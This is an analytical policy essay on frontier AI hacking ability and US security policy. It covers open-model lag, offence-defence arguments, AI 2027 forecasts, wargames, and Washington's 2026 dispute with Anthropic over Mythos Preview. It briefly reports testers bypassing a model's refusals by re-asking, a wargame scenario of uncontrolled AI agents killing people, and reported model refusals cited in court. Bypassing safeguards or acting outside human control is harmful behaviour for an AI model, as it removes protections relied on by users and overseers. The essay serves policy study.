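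A rough calculation shows what a gap of four to seven months means. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the leader's models can handle tasks about two to three times as long:

2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8

2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

Open models can also be far cheaper to run. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model completed fewer steps. Open models' safeguards are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

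Haigh expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. The institute is more cautious, noting that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Its comparison uses public release dates, so an intelligence agency that gets a model before release has a longer lead than the institute measured. A rival that steals the weights can end that lead in a day.

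On this evidence, a lead in AI hacking lasts for months rather than years, so it barely meets the definition of a cyber advantage as something a rival cannot soon match. A short lead could still have long effects, since a state might use it to plant hidden access in foreign networks that remains after the rival has caught up, or to repair its own networks. Either would require acting quickly, which gives governments a reason to hurry even if no lead is permanent.

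### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease and cost of attacking and defending. Political scientists use it to explain why some periods are more dangerous than others. When attack is easier, each side has more reason to strike and to fear that the other will.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that attackers will benefit from AI before defenders do. AI can cut the steps and time needed for much of their work, such as finding flaws and writing deceptive messages. Defensive work is harder to shorten. An AI model may propose a patch in minutes, but a hospital still has to check that the patch will not disable life-support equipment, and several teams may have to agree on when to install it. Attackers can also accept many failures, because one success may be enough.

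The Academies' experts compare the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them. Serious incidents eventually led to safer programming, new regulations and a security profession. The experts expect limits on access to frontier models and on chip exports to gain some time, but not to hold for long as the technology spreads.

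They are more hopeful about the long run, when AI could check an organisation's systems continuously instead of in occasional audits. Defenders can see far more of their own networks than an attacker can, so they may have more to gain from such tools. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to win eventually, citing the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it fail. Security specialists once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but developers now use them routinely to find flaws before attackers do. The comparison is incomplete because a fuzzer only makes programs fail, whereas the newest models can also write the exploit and attack the network.

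Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI might change each. Some seem to contradict each other, such as the arguments that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. Both can be true, since a large company has thousands of possible entrances, while its most valuable data may lie behind several barriers. AI helps attackers try more entrances, and it can help defenders add and watch more barriers.

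Lohn identified 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict, some of which help attackers and others defenders. He considers his judgements on individual arguments preliminary, and he made them before the results of 2026, but his distinction between well-defended and poorly defended organisations has held up well. A bank with a round-the-clock security team and a small water utility may use the same software, but only the bank can respond to an attack within minutes. AI could therefore make the best-defended organisations safer while the weakest become easier targets. A government might then have well-protected armed forces that depend on vulnerable ports, power companies and suppliers.

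Formal verification is the strongest technical reason to expect defenders to gain. It uses a mathematical proof that a computer can check to show that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. The proof covers every input within its terms, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The method has long been too slow for most software. Verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI models could speed up the work by writing the proofs, and the National Academies include formal verification among the defensive tasks that AI could make continuous.

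A proof that rules out a class of flaw is a more durable gain than finding and patching flaws one at a time, because even a rival with a better model cannot find a flaw of that class. But each proof covers only the chosen properties, and sometimes only under narrow conditions, such as inputs up to a set size. Proofs do not stop an employee from giving away a password or an administrator from configuring a network badly, and old equipment that nobody updates will not benefit. Proofs could shrink the supply of zero-days over several years, but attackers can already use current models.

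Even a clear advantage for attackers might bring less military power than expected. Governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but have rarely achieved broad and lasting effects with them. Lohn cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a war in which cyber weapons had a fairly limited role. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) offers three reasons for this record: attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, complex secrecy rules got in their way, and they had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

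Of his three constraints, Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage of experts most, and he argues that this will greatly increase the strategic potential of cyber operations. The AISI results support his expectation about experts, since the newest models did work that would otherwise need skilled specialists. The results are much less informative about the other two constraints. For example, a commander who wants to shut down a port to delay an invasion fleet needs to know whether it will stay closed for two hours or two weeks, and a test of taking control of a simulated company's research computers does not measure that.

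## Forecasts, interviews and crisis exercises: what a cyber advantage was expected to do

Tests can show that an AI model is able to take over a simulated network, but not how a president would respond to that news. Governments had little experience of such news until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so researchers wrote scenarios, ran crisis exercises with officials in the leading roles, and interviewed former senior security officials.

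### From fifth to second in *AI 2027*

The most specific prediction about AI's rank comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. They follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which it keeps from the public. Events in February then run as follows:

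1. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI safety institute. Its leaders want to stay on good terms with the White House, because almost nobody else could stop them.
2. Officials take most interest in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.
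3. The Pentagon considers this a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.
4. Someone proposes nationalising OpenBrain. The president follows advisers from the technology industry, who oppose the idea, and only adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract.
5. The new terms come too late, and China steals Agent-2's weights. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.
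6. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage, because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

The two ranks are illustrative guesses. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain only first place, which they reserve in a footnote for whatever crisis is under way, such as an arms build-up around Taiwan or a new war in the Middle East. They do not say what AI overtook, and no office in Washington keeps such a list. The prediction is still bolder than second place suggests, because if a passing crisis always comes first, second is the highest a lasting goal can reach, and AI would outrank even nuclear deterrence.

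In the story, AI's declared rank jumps in step 3, but its revealed rank hardly moves until step 5. The president responds to the demonstration with contract terms, and a Chinese theft later brings soldiers into the company and starts a cyber conflict. The cyber advantage does not start the race, because OpenBrain is already trying to beat China and its American competitors, mainly by automating its own research. Its models become good hackers as a by-product of learning to write code and browse the web.

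AI 2027 draws on trends in computing power and AI performance, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo also had a good forecasting record, including a 2021 prediction of sweeping controls on AI chip exports, which suggests some skill at forecasting governments as well as technology. But the authors consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the change in rank comes in February 2027. They chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A cabinet's priorities can't be extrapolated from a trend line as computing power can, and the authors don't link either rank to anything that happened in their exercises. Washington's response to Mythos Preview in 2026 offers a first comparison with real events.

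### Numbers behind the story

Dean (2025), one of the co-authors, used two measures to forecast AI hacking ability in *Security Forecast*. The first, the "hacking horizon", compares a model with a team of five top professionals. A model with a 24-hour horizon can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take such a team 24 hours. The second is an estimate of how many top hackers a model could replace, meaning the size of the team whose tasks it could do more cheaply or faster 95% of the time. The table gives his forecasts for the leading company in each country.

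| Forecast | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chinese hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Top hackers the US model replaces on 8-hour tasks | 3 | 15 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Top hackers the US model replaces on 200-hour tasks | Under 1 | Under 1 | 10 | 6,000 |
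| Slowdown of Chinese AI research from US sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of US AI research from Chinese sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

These figures make the Pentagon's excitement in February 2027 look early. On tasks of 200 hours, which are closer to a real state operation, the American model could not yet replace even one top hacker. The US lead over China was also modest:

5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 in December 2026

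24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 in April 2027

Dean asked a small group of security specialists how large such a lead would have to be for American sabotage to gain an extra month over China within three months. Their combined answer was about 23 times, a level the United States does not pass in his forecast until late 2027. His numbers therefore fit the failed retaliation in the story. They fit the claim of a critical advantage less well, unless the Pentagon mainly valued large numbers of short, simple attacks.

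The polls come from two workshops at FAR.Labs, one in Berkeley in November 2024 and one online in January 2025. In the first, 21 of the 27 people who answered thought a state would probably steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought that without legal pressure and government help, no company would protect its weights against the most capable states. Fifteen doubted that such protection was possible within six months, even with more than $100 billion of government money.

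The second workshop had only ten participants. They gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. They gave a 33% chance that, if it learned China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, it would intervene urgently and raise security to the highest level within six months. Dean disclosed that he raised the first estimate slightly, partly because heavy government involvement suited the rest of the scenario, so the adjusted estimate cannot be used to confirm that scenario. People who attend an AI security workshop are also likely to worry about theft more than most, and none of the published questions covered where AI would rank among a government's priorities.

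### RAND's simulated cabinet meetings

RAND, a non-profit research organisation that works closely with the US government, has taken the idea of a decisive cyber advantage seriously. In March 2025 its researcher Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might make possible "a splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy. To carry out such a strike, an attacker would need to be skilled at breaking into systems and to know in advance that the strike would work everywhere it mattered.

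RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting where such a question would arise. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive intelligence on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, discuss what it means and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they respond again. An exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

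Reports in the *Infinite Potential* series covered exercise scenarios about a Chinese AGI project (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a cyberattack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format that RAND's European branch ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

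| Scenario | Runs | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 per run | China launches a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months. A US company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. |
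| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups misuse AI to create biological threats. |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 per run | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks on a large scale. |

In Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a mistake about the culprit could be disastrous. Players who were unsure whether more attacks would follow leaned towards more aggressive responses.

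The players mostly asked for defensive measures: faster ways to trace an attack, experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backup systems for power and communications, and a plan for shutting down infected machines. They noted that much of the necessary talent worked for private AI companies. Some steps seemed worthwhile whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

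Players in Two Moonshots were more inclined to speed up AI itself. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese AI or accelerate American AI, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

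The comparison tentatively suggests that an AI cyberattack raises the priority of defence, while a rival's AGI project raises the priority of AI development, but the two scenarios differed in many other ways. Neither scenario gave Washington the kind of cyber advantage that moved AI up the list in *AI 2027*. RAND also planned reports on other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, in which China gains the cyber advantage. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the exercises as a source of structured feedback for a policy field that is still largely speculative.

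RAND started the Robot Insurgency project itself and paid for it with its own income and gifts. The donors included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also support work on the dangers of advanced AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. To find players, its staff began with officials whose offices dealt with AI, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then turned to people who had been recommended or had shown an interest.

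Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency's simulated cabinet were current or former government officials or staff, and seven of those had held top-level posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Much of the evidence therefore concerns what analysts think a cabinet should do. The fourth run, whose eleven players had all worked in government, most closely resembled a real cabinet.

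### An AI agent plays Beijing

The think tank CSIS tried a different design in July 2026, after real models had shown strong hacking skills. Its *Red Kraken* describes a game in which a bipartisan group from two House committees played Washington. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China was quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need.

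Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were newer weak points, such as AI systems that plan cargo movements. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The American team spread its defences widely. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then also targeted the software companies that connect shippers with the military, and finally the data behind logistics decisions. The attacks did little permanent damage but gained China time while the United States was trying to mobilise.

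Much of the attacker's success came from the rules. If a defender spreads 30 tokens evenly over ten targets, an attacker who responds to that choice needs only six to win at one of them. The AI also chose strategy and did no hacking, so the game did not test whether better hacking models would bring China these gains. It does show how a modest cyber advantage could have military value, since a delay of a few days might matter in the first week of a war over Taiwan. CSIS, which has an obvious interest in the matter, recommended that Congress fund more games with AI agents and work with think tanks like CSIS to run them.

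### What former officials told OpenAI

Four OpenAI employees interviewed senior figures in security, science and economics for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026). They thank 18 people by name, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The list also includes RAND's president and OpenAI's chief economist, but nobody then serving in the White House or the Pentagon. The paper does not report how OpenAI chose them or how many held each view.

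The interviewees mainly expressed uncertainty, and none was confident that they could predict AI's effects on international security or that they knew the best course of action. Shanahan described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Many interviewees thought the armed forces' ability to absorb AI would matter more than the technology itself. Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

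Pruet and colleagues mention cyberattacks as one of several dangers, alongside biological threats, surveillance and faster escalation in a crisis. The three questions they examine in detail are whether AI will speed up military science, whether computing power will become a basis of national power, and whether governments will still be able to keep secrets, none of which is about hacking. Their main example is submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, ten years would bring a century's worth of progress, and missile submarines that rely on hiding might no longer be safe. On this view, AI matters partly because it could affect the nuclear deterrent, so ranking the two as competing priorities is misleading.

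Pruet and colleagues give cyber as an example of "spiky AI", which has extraordinary ability in a narrow area. They place spiky AI between two simpler cases. In the first, AI improves gradually, and a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader. In the second, one country is about to gain a sudden and decisive lead, and its rival may prefer to strike first. A cyber advantage that lasts only months belongs to the spiky case, but they do not work out what a rival would do there.

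OpenAI sells AI to the US government, and its paper calls for closer cooperation between governments and AI companies, so its choice of interviewees and quotations deserves some suspicion. The main finding, that experts said they did not know what was coming, is less self-serving, because it would be unlikely to help a company promote a race with China. The interviews give a reason to doubt that experienced security officials shared a settled belief in a coming cyber advantage before Mythos Preview.

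### Bold choices that cost nothing

None of this work measured whether a cyber advantage raises AI's rank, because no player had to give anything up for AI. A player in Two Moonshots could recommend billions for data centres without cancelling a submarine. The CSIS game gave players a limited number of tokens, but they used them to choose which targets to defend. Real officials also face voters, courts and rival departments, and a mistake can end their careers or start a war. Players in a two-hour exercise risk little by acting boldly, and waiting is dull for them.

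The designers also wrote the crises. They decided that China would launch an AGI project, so the players' worry about China is hardly a finding. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency because the possible harm was so large, even though it was unclear how control might be lost. The people behind these sources are also connected. Dean took his security levels from RAND, and Pruet and colleagues cited both *AI 2027* and RAND's research. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among independent ones would be.

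In a better test, researchers would give two similar groups the same crisis and fixed defence budget, but tell only one group that the United States had the stronger hacking AI. They could then compare how much money each group moved to AI, and from where.

The existing exercises are more useful for finding gaps in planning. If experienced officials cannot say during an exercise who would shut down infected machines, they are unlikely to work it out during an attack. Exercises with different designs found similar gaps. RAND's players found that the United States lacked a plan, and *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri) concluded from separate wargames about a deadly cyberattack that policymakers had no coherent framework for cyber conflict. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommended further wargames, more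 AI expertise in government and stronger infrastructure.

Exercises can also show which beliefs drive a decision, even if they cannot predict the decision. In Two Moonshots, players' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. The same question applies to hacking, where the 2026 tests point to a lead of months. One official might conclude that such a short lead is not worth a dangerous race, while another might conclude that the country must use it before it disappears.

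## A case study: how Washington responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than six weeks after President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Officials had to decide whether they wanted the model more than they wanted to exclude its maker. Unlike the players in RAND's exercises, they had to give something up either way. The case is therefore the best public evidence of how highly the government ranks frontier AI in practice, although all the choices concerned one company that the administration disliked.

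### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months. A dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, a condition that Hegseth extended to every AI contract in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, so hacking was not in dispute.

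Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable.

Pentagon officials objected to a supplier setting any limits. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not dictate how the military may use its missiles, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. In a March 2 memo, he warned that the company could disable or alter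 its model during an operation. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to make it provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The two threats are hard to reconcile, and in the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump announced the federal ban and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase out the products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

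Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's ban and the designation under one of the laws on March 26, and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had shown with uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

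The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

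Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. These were apparently the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin had discussed, which came from the commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

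In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

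### April and May: the NSA keeps a banned company's model

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it announced Mythos Preview on April 7. It limited access to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. The NSA was one of the unnamed organisations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although it is part of the department that had just blacklisted Anthropic.

The NSA used the model, on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test the US military's defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in Pentagon systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left government told the New York Times that stopping the tests would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another former official recalled that "panic set in" when the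 Pentagon realised what it had barred itself from using.

The White House was negotiating wider access by mid-April, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports. On April 17 Amodei met Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had announced on March 2 that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

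Access to Mythos was uneven. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had received a briefing on the model but still had no access to it in late April, according to Axios. The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials were concerned about security and thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. By June, Anthropic had nevertheless expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of work with the government and others.

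In May, Pentagon officials began to speak publicly about Mythos. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. On May 14 Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called the model "a watershed moment for all of us" and predicted a revolution in warfare. He also said the United States had a strategic advantage because its companies led in frontier AI, MeriTalk reports. Nick Polk, a White House cybersecurity official at the same event, said officials were still working out what such models meant and noted that attackers would first have to get into a network.

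General Joshua Rudd, who runs both Cyber Command and the NSA, set up a joint task force to work out how to deploy commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises reporting by Politico, identifies the arrival of models like Mythos as the immediate trigger. The task force had reason to hurry because Anthropic expected comparable tools to be widely available within six to 24 months.

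In May, Trump scrapped a draft order that would have required AI companies to submit models to the government for a 90-day safety review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had run the administration's AI policy, was among those who persuaded him that the review would help Chinese competitors.

### June: restrictions that reached the NSA

Trump signed a milder executive order in June. It created what Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* calls a "voluntary framework" for AI developers. It also gave CISA, which did not have Mythos in April, a formal role in the secure deployment of frontier models. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 10 that other civilian agencies wanted the model but had not yet heard from the White House whether or how they could use it.

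The administration was much stricter with Anthropic itself. Citing national security, it imposed export controls that barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had developed the models, from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to pull back the release, so parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. The government lifted the ban after two weeks without explaining why.

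In the same month, Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defence editor later reported that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood an NSA red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a network to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Warner's remark is therefore poor evidence of what an outsider could do, since authorised testers may start with access that an enemy would have to gain. The correction does not show that the networks withstood the attack, however.

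American allies were worried too. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. The alliance expected both attackers and defenders to move faster.

In August the administration revived the idea it had rejected in May, telling the largest AI companies that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, break into classified systems or reach the networks that control nuclear weapons. Open models, including many Chinese ones, were exempt. An executive at a company briefed on the plan told the New York Times that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

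### The slow removal of Anthropic

While the NSA tested Mythos, the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude. Hegseth's original deadline was August 27. On March 6 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On April 2, a week after Lin issued her injunction, Davies issued an almost identical memo that moved the date to September 29. The main difference was that Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports.

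On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to list every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them all by September 1. This was hard even for a willing company, because software firms build on one another's products and a contractor may not know whether a program it bought relies on Claude.

Within a month, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and leave the products in place, but warned that the guidance could change again with the court cases. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and said the order to purge Anthropic was absolute. Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael was still calling the company a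 supply-chain risk on television (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

### What the government gave up, and for what

The government faced at least six trade-offs over Anthropic and its models.

| 2026 | Decision | Goal that won | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Ban Anthropic | Freedom from a supplier's limits | Claude, after a phase-out |
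| April | Let the NSA use Mythos | Access to the best hacking model | A consistent ban and part of its legal argument |
| Spring | Refuse access to about 70 more companies | Security and scarce computing capacity | Earlier repairs at those companies |
| May | Scrap the draft review order | Speed against Chinese competitors | A government check before release |
| June | Bar foreign citizens | Keeping the newest models from rivals | Some of the NSA's own access |
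| August | Pause the Air Force order | Continuity for contractors during the lawsuits | Quicker removal of Anthropic |

The Pentagon could buy similar models elsewhere, as Hegseth told Amodei, so the February ban may not show that it ranked control of its suppliers above frontier AI. Michael later said that troops using the Maven targeting software liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but if he was right, the Pentagon gave up little by leaving Anthropic. It also kept using Claude after the talks collapsed, to support operations in the war with Iran.

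One government official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside an inbox. Those limits would have slowed Claude too, so the comparison does not measure the harm done by the ban.

The NSA's exemption is the strongest evidence that a cyber advantage raised AI's priority. Officials disliked Anthropic, had publicly called it a danger to national security and were defending that position in court, yet they still used its model. This hurt their case. Lin wrote that the government's talks about Mythos were inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The D.C. judges upheld the other designation regardless, so the legal damage may prove small.

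Two details make the exemption less impressive. The NSA was not openly defying the president, because Trump's order had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products and Lin had suspended the order before Mythos came out. OpenAI also had a comparable model within weeks. The NSA may have kept using Mythos because it was better for some tasks or because tests were already under way, but the public evidence does not show which.

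The June restrictions suggest the opposite, since for two weeks they put keeping the newest models from foreigners ahead of letting all of the NSA use them. Officials could still have ranked AI highly, because governments restrict what they value. Or they may not have foreseen that the rule would cut off their own analysts, in which case it was a mistake and isn't evidence of their priorities. The quick reversal is consistent with both explanations.

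Concern about China most clearly shaped the May decision. Trump gave up a safety review because he feared a delay would help Chinese companies, which is an example of race dynamics. Scrapping the draft spared American companies a possible slowdown but did not speed them up.

The six decisions show that parts of the government valued a hacking model more than punishing its maker consistently, and that the Pentagon's leaders still refused to accept two contract terms, even to restore normal relations with the company. They cannot show where AI ranked among military priorities, because none of them involved a choice between AI and submarines, nuclear warheads or border security.

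### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* put a very similar demonstration in February 2027. The real one came ten months earlier. The table follows the scenario's six steps.

| Prediction | What happened in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company shows its secret model to the government | Anthropic briefed several agencies, then announced the model publicly | Early, but without the secrecy |
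| Officials take most interest in hacking | The NSA tested Mythos on US networks and looked for flaws in foreign ones | Early |
| The Pentagon sees a critical cyber advantage, and AI rises from fifth to second | Lyons spoke of a revolution and a strategic advantage, but the Pentagon kept its ban | Half right, with no evidence of either rank |
| The president rejects nationalisation on industry advice and tightens a contract | Hegseth threatened compulsion before Mythos, and Trump dropped compulsory review on Sacks's advice | Similar, in a different order and for different reasons |
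| China steals the model, and soldiers and spies join the company's security team | Neither the court's findings nor press accounts of the dispute describe such a theft or such a team | No sign |
| The president retaliates with cyberattacks, and forces move around Taiwan | Trump planned to discuss AI with Xi Jinping at their September meeting | No sign |

Kokotajlo and colleagues were right about the most distinctive part of their scenario, that security officials would take notice of a general-purpose model mainly because it could hack. They were also right that the president would listen to advisers from the technology industry. These predictions count in the scenario's favour because few people outside the AI industry were predicting anything so specific in early 2025.

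AI 2027 did not predict that Washington would be at odds with the leading AI company. In the scenario, OpenBrain stays on good terms with the White House, whereas the Pentagon had expelled Anthropic before the 2026 demonstration, for reasons unrelated to hacking. The scenario also portrays the government as acting in unison. In 2026, the NSA wanted the model, the Pentagon's leadership wanted Anthropic gone, the White House partly shared both aims, and judges disagreed about what was legal.

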